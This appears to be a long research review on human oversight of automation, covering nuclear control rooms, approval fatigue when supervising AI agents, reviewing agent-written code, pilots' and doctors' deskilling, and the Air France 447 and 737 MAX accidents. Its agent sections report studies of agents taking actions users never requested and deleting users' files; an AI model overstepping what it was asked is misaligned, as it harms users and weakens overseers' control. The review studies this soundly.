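*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) had already described this experiment and three others. In a similar experiment at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Its participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures, so it is weaker evidence about professional crews.

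An exploratory study from 2009 came closer to a real takeover. Automation brought a reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched performance scores, videos, interviews and an expert observer's judgements for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop. They narrowed the signs down to 17 probable cases, examined each one and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The researchers varied the displays, staffing and difficulty of the scenarios but not the degree of automation, so the study cannot show whether the crews would have done better by hand.

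In the remaining study, from 1998, the researchers tried to calculate how automated six realistic scenarios were. They counted the actions of controllers, safety systems and automatic programs, measured how long each was active, and combined the numbers in different ways. By changing the formula, they could give a scenario almost any level of automation. They suspected that degree of automation is an abstraction without much basis in real plants, which goes further than this result requires. But designers can't use the model to choose between two plants if they can't tell which is more automated.

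### Does expertise protect people?

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the main nuclear experiment. The most serious is that the procedure computer never failed. The fault was a stuck valve, which a working computer might well help the crew deal with. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the lumberjack model, which predicts what happens when people lose the automation they depend on. It is more relevant to someone buying such a computer, because equipment faults are a common reason for needing an operator. Even some defenders of the model accept that the stuck valve was a realistic failure.

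The situation awareness result is less convincing. After each scenario, Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators which plant measurements had been important. Wickens and colleagues object that a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Operators may also have worked out by the end of a scenario what they had not understood when the valve stuck, so the questions may have missed gaps in their awareness when it mattered most. The researchers had no obviously better option, since no measure of situation awareness is well established in process control.

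The crews, however, rated out-of-the-loop problems as worse with more automation, and this trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave it little weight because performance did not suffer, while Wickens and colleagues think experts' opinions on this question deserve more weight. Both positions are reasonable. Operators may have felt a difficulty that they were skilled enough to overcome, in which case a harder scenario might have worsened their performance.

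Eight crews is also a very small sample. A comparison of two conditions with that many crews has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is slightly larger than its standard deviation across crews. A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed and still matter in a nuclear plant. The same problem affects the earlier studies of professionals, because the pooling method treats any difference that is not statistically significant as no difference. In one of them, twenty air traffic controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it was counted as none.

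The last objection is that the researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare the gain from automation with the loss. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the question was open for complex workplaces and called for more experiments with professionals.

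There is good reason to expect experts to do better than students, since they know the plant, work in crews who can check one another, and learn which situations the automation handles badly. Participants in most laboratory experiments can't learn this because the failures occur at random. But experts also work with machines that hardly ever fail, whereas every crew in the nuclear experiment met a stuck valve in scenario after scenario and could hardly have been surprised after the first. The crews also had no competing task to distract them from the procedure, and Parasuraman and his colleagues had found complacency only when people were busy with something else.

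Accident investigations show that professionals fall out of the loop, but they cannot show how often this happens or how much it depends on the degree of automation. The nuclear results are a good reason not to predict a crew's performance from the degree of automation alone. They are much weaker evidence that trained crews are safe from the problem, because nobody has yet tested enough crews with a rare and unexpected failure of the automation itself.

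### Approving what an AI agent does

Someone who supervises an AI agent seldom has to watch a dial for two hours, because the agent either stops to ask for permission or hands over finished work. If it asks too often, users develop what Mitchell and colleagues, among others, call approval fatigue. They keep answering prompts but no longer pay close attention to what they are approving.

Mitchell and colleagues say that to judge each request properly, the user must keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions, the tools it is using and the information it passes to them, while some of this changes or disappears. Wanting the job finished also gives the user a reason to approve. Mitchell and colleagues add that if companies train agents on users' approvals, hasty approvals may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and so encourage more haste. They present this as a risk and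 do not measure it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people use such prompts. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another left the decisions to a reviewing model. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

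People who decided case by case let through about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, the reviewing model about 46 per cent, and people who set their own rules about 60 per cent. This last group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

Approval fatigue does not explain this well. The group with rules saw only about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for people asked to approve every action, yet it approved more of what it should have refused. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger. Yan warns that the groups differed in several ways, so the cause remains uncertain. The experiment also covers only one short session, and fatigue might take weeks of prompts to develop. It does show that people can approve a lot they never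 asked for even before they tire.

Outside the laboratory, some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a user might have to approve an ordinary-looking installation script without seeing what the code inside would do. Even an alert user cannot make an informed decision about that. Because the study collected only cases of damage, its figures do not show how often automatic approval ends badly.

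People can approve fewer actions individually and still pay as much attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. They may have learned where trouble usually starts, as an experienced plant operator does. But they can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and an agent may delete a file before then.

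### Checking finished work

A supervisor who checks finished work has more time, but the faults can be harder to see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

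One task was to calculate a club member's bill. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and neither the supplied tests nor the supplied example revealed the mistake. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The following counts show that they had not accepted the code without checking it.

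| What participants did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more through a general check or by reading the code. People failed most often at deciding what to check. Many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In five cases, participants had the evidence but did not recognize what it meant. An interface that records whether someone has run a test would therefore overstate how well they are supervising.

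Participants were usually confident even when they had failed to fix a silent defect. In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who fixed the defect spent almost twice as long on the task, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Beginners in Python, the programming language used, fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Delegating often had apparently not taught people how to check the work, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

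Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how supervision changed from one task to the next. Participants who had just seen an obvious failure fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the following task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This looks like complacency returning after a single success, but the second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

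More data supports the improvement between the two halves of the experiment. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing the results for their earlier programs. They did not check more often, but they were better at recognising a defect. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of this. One participant said that failing an earlier task suggested there might be a trap. In ordinary work, people seldom learn so quickly what they missed. They also see fewer faults than in this experiment, where the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, so their attention may drift further.

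### How experienced developers supervise agents

Professional developers can arrange their work so they do not have to watch an agent continuously. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly, 12 of them at the same large technology company. Most had at least seven years of programming experience.

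The developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked. They wrote instructions and lists of forbidden actions, agreed a plan with the agent, divided the job into small pieces and reviewed the result. This avoids much of the vigilance problem, because code, unlike an overheating reactor, can usually wait for inspection. But it also means that developers review code without having followed how it was written. One participant needed a long time to make a very small change, such as the size of some text, because the agent had written the code.

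Some developers still read every line, especially in large systems where other people relied on their understanding. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe others who trusted tests, judged the work by its plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or skimmed the agent's own summary of its changes. They tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects because they had little basis for disagreeing. One had reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it.

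Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since reading everything would use up much of the time an agent saves, and every correction means reading the code again. But interviews cannot show how many faults the shortcuts let through. The participants also gave agents fairly small tasks in the summer of 2025, which made live monitoring easier to skip. The researchers expect longer, more complicated tasks to make supervision harder.

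Developers now hand some of the supervision to agents too, and *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they delegated review more than any other part. Some let agents check the code through several rounds before looking at it themselves because, one said, "agents and humans catch different types of errors." Others kept doing some of the review so that they would still understand the project. Delegated review can remove many routine faults and save a person's attention for the rest. But if the reviewing agent misses a fault, the developer gets no warning, like the refinery operator whose alarm never sounded.

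## Do people lose their skills when machines do the routine work?

Suppose the refinery operator does spot the faulty sensor, switches off the computer and takes over, and temperature 703 then swings above and below its target for twenty minutes. Bainbridge would have expected this from somebody who had lost the skill through lack of use, but there are two other possible explanations. The operator may have started work after the computer arrived and never learned to control the process. Or the operator may still have the skill but, after years of relying on the computer, no longer concentrate hard enough to use it.

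On a single bad day these look the same. Further tests would tell them apart:

| | Earlier performance by hand | Performance when trying hard | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | Good | Poor | Improves faster than a beginner |
| Never acquired it | None | Poor | Improves at a beginner's pace |
| Has it but does not use it | Good | Good | Little to regain |

To find out whether automation was the cause, researchers would also need to know how people fare without it. Ideally, they would test how well everyone works without the machine, randomly assign some people to work with it, and retest everyone without it some months later. Some tests would be unannounced, to show how people ordinarily work, and others would reward full effort. This is hard to arrange in an airline or a hospital, and the studies of pilots and doctors each do only part of it.

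### Pilots

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots still fly, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours each. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from the basic instruments, but only two ever practised it without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows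 pilots which control movements to make.

The pilots had lost little of their hand-flying skill. While approaching the airport area without either aid, they went off course in 1 of 48 assignments, were more than 10 knots off the correct speed in 7, and were more than 300 feet off the correct altitude in 5. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0, 4 and 1, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They did worse when they had to break off a landing and climb away, a maneuver that happens fast. In one of the hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

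The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which follows the planned route automatically, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no such error. The others had mostly failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

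The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the usual warnings for them. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

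These results go against Bainbridge's expectation that the size and timing of control movements would suffer most. They are weaker evidence that automation caused the pilots' other difficulties, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers in older aircraft. Many pilots might fail to cope with false airspeed readings even at their best. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest.

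During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their skills if they daydream instead of following what the automation is doing. But pilots who find it hard to concentrate might navigate badly even if they haven't lost any skill.

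Other researchers have measured control skill in more detail. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Ebbatson found in 2009 that pilots' accuracy in flying by hand depended more on their flying in the previous few weeks than on their total career hours. Ebbatson expected a stronger effect among long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings. Ebbatson and colleagues reported related work in 2010. Casner and colleagues describe the loss they found as a degree of rustiness, with few errors serious enough to matter in operation.

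Haslbeck and colleagues tested this by comparing 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, all Airbus pilots from one European airline. They chose the pilots almost entirely at random so that the most confident could not volunteer. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month and the first officers 16.6. Each pilot flew towards Munich in the early hours, broke off a first approach, lost the autopilot and flight director, and then landed by hand, following a radio beam to the runway.

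On average, the captains strayed more than twice as far from the ideal path as the first officers did, despite having over four times as many flying hours. Seven captains (26 per cent) went outside the limits allowed in a pilot licensing test, compared with two first officers (7 per cent). However, the captains were twenty years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator training had focused on management decisions, while the first officers had practised flying by hand.

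Haslbeck and Hoermann separated some of these factors in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a similar approach, this time with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots again flew less accurately, and fleet was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or the time since flight school. Rank and age therefore probably do not explain the whole difference, though airlines do not assign pilots to fleets at random.

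Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues measured every deviation. Their results are compatible if hand control becomes less precise well before it becomes dangerous. But the long-haul pilots were short of practice largely because they made so few landings, and both fleets had autopilots. The experiments show what happens to pilots who seldom fly by hand, whatever the reason, so they do not isolate the effect of automation.

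Haslbeck and colleagues report that Veillette found in 1995 that pilots used to automated cockpits deviated more when flying by hand than those used to conventional cockpits. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reported that 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. They had also rated their skills more highly than they performed, so pilots may not notice when they need practice.

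More recent evidence mostly comes from airlines' own data. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes an analysis at one large airline, where 30 per cent of pilots made excessive, back-and-forth rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Without figures from earlier years, this result cannot show that pilots have become worse. According to the report, one reason pilots may not practise manual flying is that they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor their flying.

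### Doctors who use AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and hospitals use it to judge how well doctors search. AI programs can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, such programs raised the rate by about 8 percentage points.

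In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked what happened to doctors' performance when the program was off. They used records from four Polish centres that had introduced the program at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors worked both with and without it. They compared about three months before its introduction with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years in practice.

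| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors had kept their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. But doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any extra adenomas they missed were probably the less dangerous ones.

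A commentary quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025) called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. It may well be the first study of its kind, but several other things could explain the fall.

The detection rate may have fallen because the patients changed. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which left the centres free to take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations before introducing the AI and 1,382 after. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen whoever examined them. Adjusting for age and sex removes only part of this problem, and more than a third of the examinations had no recorded reason. The doctors may also have been working faster. They look for growths mainly while withdrawing the camera, and the researchers had no record of how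 long this took.

Chance may have contributed too. The centre with the highest rate at the start, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, 12 points. After a few unusually good months, a centre's rate will tend to fall even if nobody's skill has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the decline. The study had no comparison group of similar centres without AI, which would have shown whether detection fell everywhere that winter.

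With AI on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, higher than with AI off but still below the rate before the program arrived, although that last difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients would lower both rates, and so would a general decline in how carefully doctors looked. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation and conclude that the randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the trials compared AI with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

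Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had decades of practice and still performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they seem unlikely to have lost the skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which readers of breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. This sounds more like failing to use a skill fully than losing it. If so, a reminder or a change in routine might restore performance quickly, whereas a lost skill would take retraining.

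The clinical evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. Doctors could plausibly learn from AI, since a program that marks a growth they overlooked also shows them what such a growth looks like. To settle the question, Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with AI in some periods and without it in others.

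### Programmers learning something new

The pilots and doctors had learned their skills long before the machines arrived. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used the Python language every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at the same time. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

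Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports average scores of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the others. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen programmer without AI would outscore one with AI roughly 70 per cent of the time. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

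The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had more practice at it. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Many of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz then tested. Supervising an AI agent requires the same ability to find errors.

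Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group at work and sorted most of them into six ways of using the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
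| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the last three rows did about as well as the group without AI, or better. They tried to understand the code, even when they had not written it. Typing the AI's code instead of pasting it took longer and did not noticeably change quiz scores.

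The table is less reliable than the main result because people chose how to use the assistant, a weakness that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also points out. Perhaps better or more curious programmers ask more about concepts and would have scored well anyway. The highest score also comes from only two people. To find out whether asking questions protects learning, researchers would have to tell some people to ask questions and others to delegate.

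The main comparison was randomised, so AI access very probably did cause the lower scores, but with 52 people, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would have remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin had also told everybody to finish as quickly as possible for a fixed fee, which is a good reason to let the AI do the work. Many jobs provide the same incentive, but a programmer who will need Trio for years has more reason to learn it.

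### Giving up sooner

A larger set of experiments tested people on tasks they could mostly do already. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Some worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant that gave the answer on request, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

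| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because they wanted only people who could do basic fractions. But people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers, so the group without AI lost far more people, which probably left it better at maths than the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before anyone could use the AI, and both groups lost similar shares of people. The difference in correct answers shrank to 6 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

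The second experiment is therefore the better guide to AI's effect on fractions, and the effect is small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had never had AI would do better about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The reading experiment found a larger difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and people who had used AI also skipped significantly more problems.

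An adult is very unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions after ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot. One likely cause of the difference is practice, because people without AI had just solved a run of similar problems themselves. Another is effort. Liu and colleagues think people who get answers in seconds come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone starts to feel like more trouble than before. The skipped reading questions fit this idea and suggest that some people still had the skill but did not bother to use it. Paying participants for correct answers in the final test would help show how many.

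In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for the group without AI. The few who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89 per cent. Ignoring the assistant should not make anyone better at fractions than people who never had one, so this group was probably more determined from the start, even though all the groups had similar scores beforehand. The other differences may also partly reflect who chose to use the AI in each way.

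Nobody knows how long these effects last, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately. They also did not study people who use AI every day for months.

### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. In supervised computer rooms, 211 American undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and writing an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Everyone then took a test and returned about a week later for another test and essay, all without AI.

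Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Their second essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question. Cheating was more common in the AI group and may explain some of the gain on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that it explains at most a third.

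The students could not save time by using AI, because the sessions had a fixed structure, and they knew that their performance would affect their pay. Those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. AI can do a student's reading, but most of these students asked it to explain ideas. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, solving the tasks was the main way to learn, and the AI could solve them. This is probably the most important difference between the two studies.

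Contractor and Reyes also found that about half of the students who used AI had worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while a third had let it do the work. In the first session, those who let it do the work handed in much better essays than students without AI, but they lost this advantage a week later, when they had to write alone. Students who had asked for explanations kept more of their gains, although again they had chosen how to use the AI. The weakest quarter of students, judged by earlier grades or admission tests, gained almost nothing from access to AI.

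Experiments elsewhere have produced both gains and losses. Contractor and Reyes combined their results with those of other randomised experiments, 13 in all, and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Many of the gains came from AI tutors that drew on a teacher's guidance or a course text, while many of the losses came when AI could do the practice for the learner. For example, high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower in a later exam without it. In a study by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved students' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

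The average gain should therefore give employers little reassurance. Companies usually buy AI to do work rather than to tutor staff, and people learn on the job largely by doing the tasks that the AI now does. The experiments also held study time roughly constant, whereas an employee who finishes early usually gets another task. Contractor and Reyes similarly note that students may use the time they save for something other than studying.

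### How fast, how much and for how long?

Among skills people have already mastered, keeping track of a situation and deciding what to do next seem to fade soonest. The 1971 experiment found a marked loss within four months. It tested the same people before and after, so it is better evidence of decay than a comparison of different pilots. Pilots keep the ability to fly by hand for longer, though they become less precise. If thinking skills do fade faster, that is a problem for people who supervise AI, because they mostly hand over thinking. However, the 1971 pilots had only recently learned to fly on instruments, and a programmer with twenty years' experience may forget much more slowly.

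In the best-controlled experiments, the effect of AI on unaided performance ranged from a loss of three quarters of a standard deviation to a gain of a quarter, depending mainly on whether AI replaced practice or supported it. No experiment that found a loss showed that it was permanent. Contractor and Reyes measured performance after a week and found a lasting gain.

The randomised experiments give strong evidence that AI can stop people from learning something, and reasonable evidence that it can make them try less hard immediately afterwards. But they lasted minutes or hours, and mostly involved beginners or simple tasks. For experienced professionals over months or years, we have to rely on comparisons between groups of pilots and on before-and-after records from hospitals, where other causes are hard to exclude. It is well established that skills decay without practice, but we do not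 know how much of that decay automation causes in an ordinary working life, when people still do some of the job themselves.

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained by running them manually. An experienced operator who gets rusty still has skills to recover, but a successor who has let the computer do everything may never have developed them. The experiments with programmers provide better evidence for the second danger than for the first.

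None of the studies took away only the routine cases and then measured how people coped with the hard ones, so they cannot provide real figures to replace the invented ones in the worked example of the automated plant. The pilots who practised odd instrument readings did no better, which suggests that even practice aimed at hard cases may not carry over to a new one. If routine practice carries over just as badly, manual operators were less prepared for the hard cases than their managers assumed.

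## Who is held responsible when the operator cannot rescue the system?

Operators usually remain responsible for a takeover even if they have lost the skill it needs, or never had it. When a takeover fails and people die, someone has to divide responsibility between the operator and the people who designed and ran the system. Air accident investigators look for causes to prevent future crashes and leave blame to the courts, so the same accident can get two rather different official explanations.

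### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

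The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the next four minutes. The copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but he didn't lower the nose enough. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly. The captain came back about half a minute later, when the aircraft was already falling fast. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

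The original fault was fairly mild. Each speed display was wrong for about a minute at most, and the procedure was to set a safe pitch and thrust. But the screen showed no message that the speeds disagreed, so the pilots had to work it out from a list of other failures. They noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure.

The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data behind the warning as invalid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall, the data became valid again and the warning came back. A confused pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

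The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. It listed the copilot's control movements and the missed procedure among the events that led to the crash, and then tried to explain them. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude, and the disconnection had startled them. The investigators also criticised the underlying assumption that a crew will always be able to control the flight path at first and quickly diagnose the fault. That assumption closely resembles the "magic human" that Trentesaux and Millot found in factory design.

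Several other things went wrong. The industry already knew that the probes could ice up, and Air France had modified the first of its aircraft two days before the crash. The European regulator had examined the problem and decided not to require airlines to replace the probes. The captain left the cockpit without giving specific instructions for crossing the storm zone ahead. Other crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure, but nobody had recognised this as a pattern and corrected it.

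Those other crews also failed, and nearly all the pilots in a simulator study by Casner and colleagues coped badly with false airspeed readings. This makes it harder to attribute the accident to two unusually poor pilots.

A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that an appeal court convicted both on 21 May 2026 and found them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026) reports that both rejected the charges and said they would appeal.

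"Solely and entirely" is hard to reconcile with the investigators' list of causes, which includes what the pilots did. The court, however, was deciding whether the companies were guilty of manslaughter. Prosecutors had to establish that the companies were negligent and that their negligence caused the crash (Khaleej Times, *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash*, 2026). If poor training makes a pilot's mistake likely, the company can still be responsible for a crash that the mistake helped cause.

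### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. If a sensor on one side of the aircraft measured too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the tail again.

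*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had judged the danger of a false activation. Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise the resulting movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, immediately relieve the force on the control column, and follow any memorised procedure that applied. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allowed these assumptions.

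Boeing had pilots try a false activation of MCAS in a simulator. The simulation moved the tail as MCAS would, but left out the faulty sensor that might trigger it, so the pilots didn't face the other effects of a bad sensor. These included warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified a false MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". The Indonesian KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) explains that a "hazardous" failure, the next grade up, must have a probability below one in ten million, which generally means using two sensors. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one at a time, so Boeing was in effect relying on the pilots instead of the second sensor.

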